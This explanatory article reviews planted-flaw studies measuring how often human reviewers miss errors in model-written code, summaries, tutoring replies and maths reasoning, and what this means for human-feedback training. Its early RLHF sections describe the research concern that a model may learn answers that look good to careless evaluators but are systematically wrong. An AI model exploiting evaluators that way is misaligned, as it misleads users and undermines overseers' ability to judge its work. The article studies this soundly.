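# How often people miss flaws planted in language-model outputs, and what that means for human feedback

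## What does a planted-flaw study measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write code, summaries, medical advice and draft letters, and people check much of this output. AI companies pay reviewers to rate answers and use the ratings in training, and programmers read generated code before they run it. How often these people miss mistakes matters, but it is hard to measure. A reviewer who reports three bugs in a program may have found all of them, or she may have missed 27 out of 30. Nobody can tell which without a complete list of the bugs, and for most of what models write, no complete list of errors exists. A second reviewer helps only partly, because a bug that one person missed may well be hard for the next person to spot too.

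A planted-flaw study avoids the problem by creating the answer key in advance. The experimenter puts an error into an output, gives the output to reviewers and counts how many fail to find it. That error is a *planted flaw*, while an error that a model made on its own is a *natural flaw*. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs in programs to train and test programmers. He took the idea from a radar surveillance system that put artificial aircraft on its operators' screens to keep them alert and to estimate how many real aircraft they would spot. Weinberg admitted that planted bugs were less realistic than the artificial aircraft, and the flaws planted in modern studies may also differ from natural ones.

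### Where an overlooked flaw enters training

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. In outline it has three steps:

1. People judge outputs. Typically a person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. That judgement is a *preference label*.
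2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on a large number of these judgements, until it can predict how people would score an answer that nobody has rated.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that get a high score from the reward model.

An overlooked flaw enters at step 1, where people judge the answers. If one answer reads smoothly but gives a wrong date, and the other is clumsy but gives the right date, a reviewer who doesn't notice the error prefers the smooth one. Her label records only which answer she preferred. The reward model is fitted only to these labels, so it scores answers of that kind highly, and step 3 pushes the language model towards writing more of them.

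OpenAI researchers ran two of the best-known planted-flaw studies because they were concerned about the limits of human evaluation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried that a model might learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but are systematically wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) call people's limited ability to evaluate outputs a fundamental limitation of RLHF. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people rating model answers, provides some evidence that the worry is realistic. The evaluators had difficulty detecting logical contradictions, and they rarely marked a model down when it lacked the information and offered a related event or a generic procedure instead.

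### Miss rate, catch rate and false alarms

The *miss rate* is the share of known flaws that a reviewer fails to find. The *catch rate* is the share that the reviewer does find, so the two add up to one:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{known flaws not found}}{\text{known flaws}} = 1 - \text{catch rate}$$

A miss rate means little by itself, because a reviewer can bring it down to zero by objecting to everything. Such a reviewer would raise *false alarms*, which are reports of flaws that are not real. An experimenter can measure these as the share of clean texts that the reviewer flags or, if every text has a flaw, by checking each complaint and counting the share that are unfounded.

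*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) shows why a study should count false alarms as well as misses. It uses clinical texts from exam questions and hospital notes, not model outputs, with one error planted in roughly half of them. The test set has 475 flawed texts and 450 clean ones, so a reviewer who flagged everything would miss nothing but be wrong about nearly half. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model since overtaken by newer ones, flagged between 93% and 100% of the flawed texts, depending on the type of error, but judged only 67% of all texts correctly. These figures imply that it also flagged about 62% of the clean texts. Two doctors who checked part of the test set missed more errors but judged more texts correctly overall (80% and 72%). Miss rate alone would rank o1-preview well above both doctors, even though its false alarms would make it a poor choice for checking notes.

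The same trade-off shows up when reviewers write comments. A *critique* is a written comment that points out a problem in an output, and a *critic model* is a language model that writes critiques of another model's output. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a given bug, and that critic models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. Seeing these critiques can change both how often a person catches real flaws and how often she reports false ones. This is one reason to distinguish *assisted review*, in which a person sees a critic model's critiques, from *unassisted review*, in which she does not.

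A hint about how many errors to expect can change how many a reviewer reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o reviewed a passage with four annotated errors. With no hint, it reported one. When the prompt led it to expect six, it reported six, but five of those were trivial or not errors at all. Counting the reports without matching them to the annotated errors would have suggested a large improvement. This is one hand-picked case with a machine reviewer, but people who know that an experimenter has hidden something in a text presumably also look harder and guess more. Interpreting a miss rate therefore requires taking into account what the reviewers knew beforehand.

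An average miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If ten reviewers each check ten planted flaws and miss 50% overall, a different five reviewers may have missed each flaw, or all ten may have found the same five flaws and missed the rest. A kind of flaw that most reviewers miss is a *systematic miss*. More reviewers of the same sort will do little to catch it, but they will usually catch flaws that people miss by chance.

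### How researchers plant a flaw

The most direct way to plant a flaw is to edit something a model has already written. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to do this with ChatGPT's answers to coding requests. In one example, the request is for a Python function that makes a list of `n` lists. The correct code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, builds `n` separate empty lists. The programmer changes it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list `n` times, so editing one entry edits them all. The programmer then writes a description of the bug, as if they had found it in code review, and that description serves as the answer key.

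McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for not simply using unedited answers. Many unedited answers contain no serious problem, and raters struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique or to notice what it has left out. Raters agreed with each other considerably more about which critique was better when they had an answer key describing the planted bug.

The programmers also made the task hard on purpose. They were supposed to check that a critic model missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The resulting miss rate applies to difficult bugs and shouldn't be taken as the rate for the errors a model ordinarily makes.

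Ben Abacha and colleagues also planted errors by editing, but their safeguard was meant to ensure that a careful reader could detect the errors from the text. For the hospital notes, medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one, and each replacement had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. Without a rule like that, a planted flaw may be impossible to detect from the text, and a miss then reflects the experimenter's choices more than the reviewer's ability.

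Another way to plant a flaw is to write a whole answer that misleads. Saunders and colleagues studied summaries of one aspect of a longer passage, and had the same person write an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. The misleading summary was meant to be severely flawed and clearly wrong, yet take readers a long time to see through. It could contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or leave out an important detail. The writer also wrote down the "intended" critique, which serves the same purpose as the programmer's bug description. Writing a whole summary allows more freedom than swapping a word, but the result is a person's idea of a deceptive summary, and a model might go wrong quite differently.

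Lastly, a model can insert the error, which takes little effort, but someone has to check the result. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, instructed GPT-4 to write answers to everyday questions with a set number of minor or major factual errors. Some answers contained no errors, so the researchers reviewed every answer by hand and edited where necessary. Newer models do this more reliably, though not perfectly. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models inserted into scientific papers, human annotators accepted 53 of 59 insertions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 by GPT-5 as valid scientific errors. If a researcher left the other six Gemini insertions in the answer key, a reviewer who found every real error and raised no false alarms would still appear to miss about 10% of the errors.

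The opposite mistake is to treat the key as complete. A text with a planted flaw can also have natural flaws, and reporting one of those is not a false alarm. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the writer of each misleading summary to judge whether each of the other critiques of it was valid, and reviewers had found valid problems that the writer did not intend.

### What counts as a catch

Even with a perfect answer key, somebody has to decide what counts as finding the flaw. An invented example shows how much the result depends on that decision. A model summarises a lease and writes that the tenant must give 30 days' notice, but the lease requires 60. Twenty reviewers get the lease and the summary, and they can edit the summary and leave comments. Twelve edit something. Seven of those change 30 to 60, and five of those seven also comment that the notice period was wrong.

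| A reviewer has caught the flaw if she... | Catches | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| edits the draft in any way | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| corrects the notice period | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| names the wrong notice period in a comment | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 75% |

The reviewers, the draft and the flaw are the same in every row. Counting any edit is too generous, since five of the twelve editors perhaps fixed a comma and left the tenant with the wrong date. Counting only comments is strict in a way that may be unfair, because two people repaired the error and didn't bother to mention it. For someone who wants to know how many wrong summaries would go out, the 65% is the number to use. A clean copy of the summary would help as well. If another twenty reviewers got one with the right notice period and nine of them edited it anyway, the twelve edits to the flawed draft would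 be weak evidence that anybody had noticed anything. (Twenty is also a small group, and chance alone could move any of these figures a fair way.)

Published studies differ in the same way. The OpenAI studies measure whether a critique mentions the flaw. McAleese and colleagues showed raters a description of the bug next to a critique and had them score whether the critique included it, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"), with 4 for unsure. Raters agreed with each other more on this question than on whether a critique was thorough or contained nitpicks, which makes it a fairly reliable measure. But it requires the reviewer to put the problem into words.

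Ben Abacha and colleagues scored each doctor on whether they flagged the text as containing an error, picked out the right sentence, and wrote a good correction. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes the same three subtasks, so the scheme is still in use. The miss rate depends a lot on which score is used. For errors in the next step of a patient's management, one doctor flagged 83% of the flawed texts but picked out the right sentence in only 60%, so the miss rate was 17% by the first score and 40% by the second. Some of those flags were presumably lucky guesses, or prompted by a sentence that was correct.

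The doctor who was better at flagging texts scored lower on corrections, with 0.45 against the other doctor's 0.71. This difference probably reflects medical skill less than it seems to, because the score measures how closely a correction resembles the reference sentence, and the doctor with the lower score wrote longer corrections. This type of scoring can also penalise a correct synonym. In one text the reference diagnosis was Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and several models answered with X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease.

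The remaining method is to see whether the flaw lowers the rating. Wu and Aji had people compare answers in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two answers have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of answer A against answer B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Crowd workers rated correct answers of about 100 words at 1091 and answers of the same length with about three major factual errors at 1025. The formula gives the correct answer an expected score of 0.59, where 0.5 would mean that the errors made no difference. Experts rated the correct answers at 1162 and the flawed ones at 892, for an expected score of 0.83.

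A small drop in rating is poor evidence about what people noticed, because they may have seen an error and forgiven it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the overall scores of model outputs with separate marks for ten types of error. A factual error lowered the expected score much less than a refusal to answer did. Many of the crowd workers may have overlooked most of the errors, but they could also have noticed them and taken little off the score.

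Training, however, depends on the rating, because a reward model of the kind described above learns only from reviewers' judgements. Suppose a reviewer spots the wrong notice period but still picks that summary because it is otherwise the better of the two. She has caught the flaw, but her preference label is the same as if she had missed it.

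## How often do reviewers miss bugs planted in model-written code?

Code suits planted-flaw studies because people can usually determine whether a bug is real, by running the program if necessary. McAleese and colleagues tested their critic models on code partly because judging problems in code is less subjective than judging them in open-ended conversation. In their experiment, which OpenAI published in June 2024, experienced reviewers caught far fewer planted bugs than the language models of the time did. The exact human miss rate is less clear.

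### Making the test bugs

The code came from requests and answers that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The programs were short. In the training data, answers with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), which is probably a few dozen lines.

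A contractor then planted a bug by replacing `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`. The change is easy to overlook because both versions print as `n` empty lists. To catch it, a reviewer has to know that the second version repeats a single list, or think of a test that changes one list and checks the others.

The rule that a critic model had to miss each new bug at least once in three attempts was loosely enforced. Even if strictly enforced, it would remove most of the bugs that a critic nearly always catches but leave many that it usually catches. If a critic catches a bug with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability $1 - p^3$. A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time would therefore pass the filter 14% of the time, and one that it catches 80% of the time would pass almost half the time.

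OpenAI replaced the contractors' critic twice while collecting bugs, so the contractors wrote much of the set against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT, the critic OpenAI was training.

The edits could also have left a trace, such as an odd change of style, that revealed the bug even to a reader who didn't understand the code. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained *discriminators*, models that only predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, as one would expect if detecting the bugs takes some understanding of programming.

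### Fifty minutes per program

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each example. They could run the code and use reference manuals. They could also decline tasks, but declined only 4%, typically because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken.

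Each reviewer wrote a critique. Raters from the same pool then saw four critiques of the same program side by side and scored whether each one mentioned the planted bug. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each critique, and nobody rated their own.

This scoring gives reviewers credit only for finding the planted bug. The diagram of the procedure also shows a function named `reverse_list` that returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which drops the last item instead of reversing the list, though this may just be a mistake in the diagram. A reviewer who reported only an error like this would have found a real bug but would still count as having missed the planted one.

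The reviewers caught substantially fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues show the human catch rate only as a bar in a chart, without a percentage, so any exact figure people quote was estimated from the bar's height.

After looking at the human critiques in some detail, McAleese and colleagues put most of the shortfall down to three causes, in this order:

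1. People wrote shorter reviews. Without a model's help they made fewer comments, even with a median of 50 minutes per task.
2. People sometimes lacked the knowledge that the task required, for instance of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply very hard to spot.

The researchers judged the order of these causes from reading the critiques and didn't run a separate experiment to test it. If they are right about the first cause, part of the human miss rate depends on how much people wrote. A reviewer who had to list ten possible problems might well have caught more of the bugs, though she would presumably have raised more false alarms too.

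McAleese and colleagues also think it "surely possible" to find people who would beat the models. Their reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI used in production, though not the best programmers available. Such contractors are arguably the more relevant group for RLHF, because their judgements are the ones used in training.

### What the critics caught on their own

The experiment compared people with two models, ChatGPT and CriticGPT. ChatGPT was simply prompted to write a critique. CriticGPT was a model of the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, using RLHF on contractors' rankings of critiques of buggy code. In its standard form, CriticGPT picked from 28 candidate critiques the one with the best combination of reward-model score and number of highlighted passages. The chosen critiques highlighted four passages on average.

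The main results for the critics are also shown in charts. One plot shows five versions of the critics on an axis marked at 70% and 80% of planted bugs caught, so their catch rates were roughly around those values. The text does give a figure for an especially hard subset, the tenth of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in those cases.

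Critics missed fewer bugs when they were larger and when they were trained specifically for the task. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of different sizes and estimated that ChatGPT would have needed around 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT ran without its search step. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to bugs of this kind.

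The test was biased against the model critics in one way, because contractors had tried to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed but had not selected for bugs that people missed. But it also favoured CriticGPT, which was trained on bugs that the same kind of contractor had planted by the same procedure. The reported token counts imply that its training data included roughly 7,000 answers with such bugs. This training can't explain the whole gap between models and people, though, because ordinary ChatGPT didn't have it and still caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

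But CriticGPT and ChatGPT both reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one published example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. GPT-4's code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also have opened files in a folder called `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT pointed out this security hole. It also objected that the function opened files for reading only, and warned that this could create vulnerabilities, although the request hadn't mentioned writing to files. Someone using these critiques without help would have to work out which complaint mattered.

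These results are for critics from 2024, and critics have improved since. In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI wrote that it had designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that it wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer reviewers can read a whole code repository and run code. GPT-5.1-Codex, which is no longer current, found more real bugs and made fewer spurious comments than GPT-5.

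The result for human reviewers hasn't dated in the same way, but their job has changed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the same research, lists among its limitations that the answers were quite short and that each error could be pointed out in one place. Coding tools now often change several files at once, and a reviewer may notice a mistake only by comparing two of them. Such a bug is probably harder to catch than one in a few dozen lines.

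### Developers working with a coding agent

A search for similar tests from 2025 and 2026 found few studies, only one of which reports how many planted bugs developers caught. The search was far from exhaustive and barely covered security holes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the one study that reports this, had 36 people write Python functions with the help of a coding agent, a model that edits the program itself when a user asks for a change. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and 6 described themselves as beginner Python programmers, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced.

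Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied with the solution.

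They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, and missed the other 43.

| Silent defects | Catch rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 39% | 61% |
| First round | 28% | 72% |
| Second round | 51% | 49% |
| Beginners | 17% | 83% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% | 61% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% | 43% |
| Task with the lowest catch rate | 8% | 92% |
| Task with the highest catch rate | 75% | 25% |

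This is a small study. If the 71 results were independent, the 95% margin of error would put the overall catch rate between about 28% and 51%. They aren't quite independent, because most participants contributed two. The rates for beginners and advanced programmers rest on about a dozen tasks each. The trend with skill is still plausible, and it narrowly reached statistical significance. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to how many defects people resolved.

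The variation between tasks is probably more informative than the average. If three people with the same chance of catching each defect as these participants checked each program independently, at least one of them would catch the easiest defect about 98% of the time, but the hardest only about 22% of the time. Using the 39% average would give 78% for both, which would hide the fact that nearly everybody misses the hardest defect.

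Participants were almost as confident when they missed a bug as when they caught it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so accepting every change the reviewer felt sure about would have let through most of these bugs. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

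Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. They rated themselves 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was useful mainly for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves higher weren't measurably more thorough than people who rated themselves lower. Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8. The longer time includes repairing the bug, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have caught the rest.

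Many people who missed a defect had done some checking. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, participants made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have revealed the defect, or saw such evidence and misinterpreted it. Running a function on an ordinary input, for instance, can't expose a fault that appears only in an unusual case.

The improvement in the second round is harder to interpret. Participants had practiced by then, and between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, which may have made them more suspicious. Their confidence in their own work on the silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, so any added wariness didn't show in their ratings.

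A visible failure may also make people briefly more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but one catch in 11 attempts is weak evidence. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

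These figures aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as caught only if the participant fixed it, so noticing a bug but failing to fix it counted as a miss. OpenAI's contractors only had to describe the bug. The participants were building something and could hand it in as soon as it seemed to work, while OpenAI paid its contractors specifically to look for faults, and the contractors took far longer. The participants could also ask the agent about its code, so they had some help with their review. Their situation is closer to how many programmers use these tools, and their 61% miss rate suggests that passing checks and a satisfied user are weak evidence of correct code.

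### Are people warier of code from a model?

People might catch more bugs when they know that a model wrote the code, since programmers report being stricter with it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving a change written by AI than one written by a person.

Experiments provide less evidence that this caution helps reviewers find more bugs. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in human-written Python code and gave it to 32 software practitioners, with some passages falsely labelled as the work of a language model. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time on a passage when it had the label, up to 60% more for complex code, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, was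 about the same. The researchers deliberately didn't score how many faults the participants found, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped them find more.

Rahman and colleagues also describe a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions to code. Labeling a revision as written by a person or by AI had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but Rahman and colleagues give no acceptance rates, so the size of this effect is unclear. The finding is still consistent with the concern that miss rates from OpenAI's short programs, which were a few dozen lines of Python, may well underestimate how often reviewers miss bugs in the larger changes that coding agents now make.

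The closest evidence on how often reviewers miss security holes comes from a study of people writing code. Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Nobody planted the holes, so the experiment doesn't measure a catch rate, but this confidence resembles that of the participants who handed in silent defects.

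## How often are errors planted in summaries, answers and reasoning missed?

In experiments with summaries, answers and reasoning, people missed anywhere from about 5% to 85% of the planted errors. Much of that spread seems to come from how hard they were looking and what they could check against. A programmer can test code by running it, but a reader has to check a summary against the original text, and nothing in the summary shows where to look for what it leaves out. Chatbot answers can be even harder to check, since people often ask about things they don't know.

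### Summaries written to mislead

The assistance experiment by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI dates from June 2022. Reviewers got a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) and a summary of one topic in it, such as the story's setting. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the closing words reveal that he is Minecraft Steve. The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom but doesn't mention that the kingdom is in a video game. A reviewer who skimmed the passage could easily think the summary was fine.

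Each topic had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a single contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading. People therefore wrote all the planted flaws. Reviewers assessed each kind of summary with or without help from a critic model, which made six conditions. Six reviewers took one condition each, and none had seen the passage before.

The researchers set no time limit. They asked reviewers to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. But they also asked reviewers to read only as much of the passage as they needed. This may have raised the miss rate, because a selective reader is likely to skip the lines that would expose a misleading summary.

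In the assisted conditions, reviewers also saw eight critiques from the critic model (fewer if some were duplicates), each with the model's score for its helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Afterwards, the contractor who had written the misleading summary checked whether each reviewer had found the intended flaw.

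| Misleading summaries | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for the intended flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Miss rate | 73% | 55% |
| Rough 95% range for the miss rate | 63–83% | 45–65% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The ± is one standard error, so the 95% range extends about twice as far on each side. Assistance raised the catch rate by 18 points. If the two groups' results are independent, the standard error of that difference is

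$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7 \text{ points}$$

and its 95% range runs from about 4 to 32 points. The results probably aren't fully independent, because both groups reviewed the same summaries, and a flaw that is hard for one person tends to be hard for the next. That would make the difference somewhat more certain than this calculation suggests.

Saunders and colleagues write that assisted reviewers found the intended flaws 50% more often. This understates their result, since 45 divided by 27 is 1.67, or about 67% more. The ratio is imprecise, though. If we again treat the two groups as independent, the data are compatible with ratios from about 1.1 to 2.5.

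A miss rate of 73% is high even for flaws that people designed to be hard to find. One reason may be that reviewers wrote few critiques. If 73% of their critiques were valid and they wrote 0.62 valid ones per summary, they wrote about 0.85 critiques per summary. At least 15% or so of the reviews therefore contained no critique, even though the writers had aimed to put a severe flaw in each of these summaries and the researchers had asked for as many critiques as possible. McAleese and colleagues later blamed short reviews for many of the bugs that their contractors missed in code.

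With the critic's help, reviewers wrote more critiques, and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid ones also rose. By the same calculation, reviewers wrote about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.39 with it. The person who wrote the summary decided which critiques were valid, and a neutral judge might have judged some of them differently.

The 55% miss rate was also measured with a critic model from 2022, so it is out of date as an estimate of how much people miss with a critic's help. The 73% is less dated because it was measured without a critic.

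The model-written summaries had no answer key. Unassisted reviewers criticised 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted reviewers criticised 78% and gave 4.9. If all these complaints were justified, unassisted reviewers found nothing wrong with at least 31% of the flawed summaries. But some probably weren't, since more than a quarter of the critiques of the misleading summaries were invalid. Across all the summaries, the largest increases with assistance were in minor complaints and complaints about missing information, although assisted reviewers also reported more major and critical problems. Reviewers criticised summaries from more capable models less often.

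### Errors from a tutoring chatbot

OpenAI's reviewers were only looking for faults, whereas people who use a chatbot are usually trying to get something else done. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people using a chatbot to learn introductory statistics. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was working on. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the web while they did practice problems. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

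Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, a miss rate of about 85%, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the university where Li works.

Some of the learners counted as missing an error may have noticed it and carried on without pressing the button. The practice problems give some idea of how often this happened. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, while learners whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. If everyone who noticed an error did as well as the error-free group, then at most about half of the learners can have noticed (30% divided by 60%), even if everyone else got the problem wrong. The true miss rate would then be at least about 50%. It could be lower if many learners realised that a reply was wrong but couldn't work out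 the right answer.

Some participants checked a reply only when it clashed with what they already knew. That is reasonable for an expert, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a clash. This probably explains part of the gap between these learners and the people in the other experiments, who had a source text or a worked calculation in front of them.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. When replies were shorter, learners detected more of the errors that involved logical fallacies, but they didn't consult other sources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The lower adoption of wrong answers isn't good evidence that learners had become better at finding errors,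 because a warning in every reply doesn't show which replies are wrong. They may have just relied on the chatbot less.

Errors don't always hurt learners as much as they did in the statistics course. For *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues assigned 252 learners to four groups, which all worked on twelve maths problems. One group got no feedback, and the others got feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those who knew more maths beforehand judged its accuracy better. So they noticed at least some of the errors, but because they rated the feedback as a whole, the ratings don't show how often they missed individual errors.

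The group whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than the group that got none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The learners did spend longer on the problems and report more confusion. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. Perhaps people notice errors more easily when a source is always wrong than when it is often right, but the experiment didn't test this directly. The chatbots people use are much more like the source that is often right.

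Planting errors in a live conversation also makes it harder to keep a reliable answer key. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built their own chatbots. If a grading model gave a student's set-up a low rating for clarity, specificity or coherence, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong. The interface gave no sign of this. The researchers tested the method during development, but when a system writes errors during the conversation, nobody can check them by hand before the student sees them. Students who wrote poor instructions also met more errors, which would make it hard to compare their catch rates with other students'.

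These studies all concern teaching. Wu and Aji's experiment covered everyday factual questions, but its ratings don't give a miss rate.

### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

Language models can write out the steps that lead to an answer, known as a *chain of thought*. In principle this makes errors easier to catch, because the reader can check one step at a time. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school maths problems. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50 square feet, because the room is 5 feet by 10. A unit error, one of the nine error types in the study, might turn the 60-inch width into 6 feet.

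The participants were 125 undergraduates who had all taken a maths course beyond high school. Each judged ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. One solution was correct and the other nine each had a different type of planted error. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly, less than the 90% they would have scored by calling every solution wrong.

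The 73.5% includes the correct solution, so the share of errors missed could be anywhere from 18%, if these students never recognised the correct solution, to 29%, if they always did. They also had to name the faulty step, and did so correctly 66.1% of the time. If that figure covers all the flawed solutions, the miss rate by this stricter standard is 34%. If it covers only the solutions they had already marked as wrong, they located only about half of the errors.

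These were elementary sums, so lack of knowledge can't explain many of the misses. Students spent about a minute on each solution and may have read too quickly. They may also have expected more of the solutions to be right than actually were. Someone who assumes that half are right has a reason to accept a doubtful one, but in this experiment that was nearly always a mistake.

The way solutions were presented affected how well students checked them. When students saw the solution as a diagram of linked steps, they judged 85.6% correctly and located the faulty step 85.2% of the time. This comparison needs some caution, because the paper reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, locating errors and response time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of them are probably copying errors.

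*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found that the layout of the reasoning mattered even more. The researchers took correct solutions by GPT-5, a 2025 model, and planted either a miscalculation or a false premise in some of them. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, located 95.5% of the errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the clean versions. When the model had written a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the clean versions, yet more participants chose this format as their favourite than any other. They located the smallest share of errors, 52.2%, in solutions that followed an abstract template.

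People missed under 5% of the errors in plain step-by-step text in the study by Lim and colleagues, but about a third in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Lim and colleagues showed each participant the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. After a few versions, a participant would have a good idea of the right answer and could more easily notice a faulty step. The students in the study by Zhou and colleagues saw nine types of error, including missing steps, and had no other versions to compare.

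The sample was also small. Each participant judged one solution per format, so each format's results are based on at most 50 judgements, split between flawed and clean versions. The 95.5% figure is consistent with 21 catches out of 22, and 52.2% with 12 out of 23. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but the individual percentages could easily be 10 or 20 points off.

Both experiments used short solutions, not anything like a mathematical proof. GPT-5's solutions averaged about four steps, and the longest in the earlier study had seven. A reader can recheck every step of such a solution in a minute or two, which isn't practical for a long proof, so people probably miss errors in long proofs more often than they did in these experiments.

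Another advantage of sums is that a reader can redo a doubtful step to see who is right. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested moral judgements, which no calculation can settle. Each of 800 crowd workers saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether it was acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. The worker then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some workers saw clean reasoning, while others saw reasoning with a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail.

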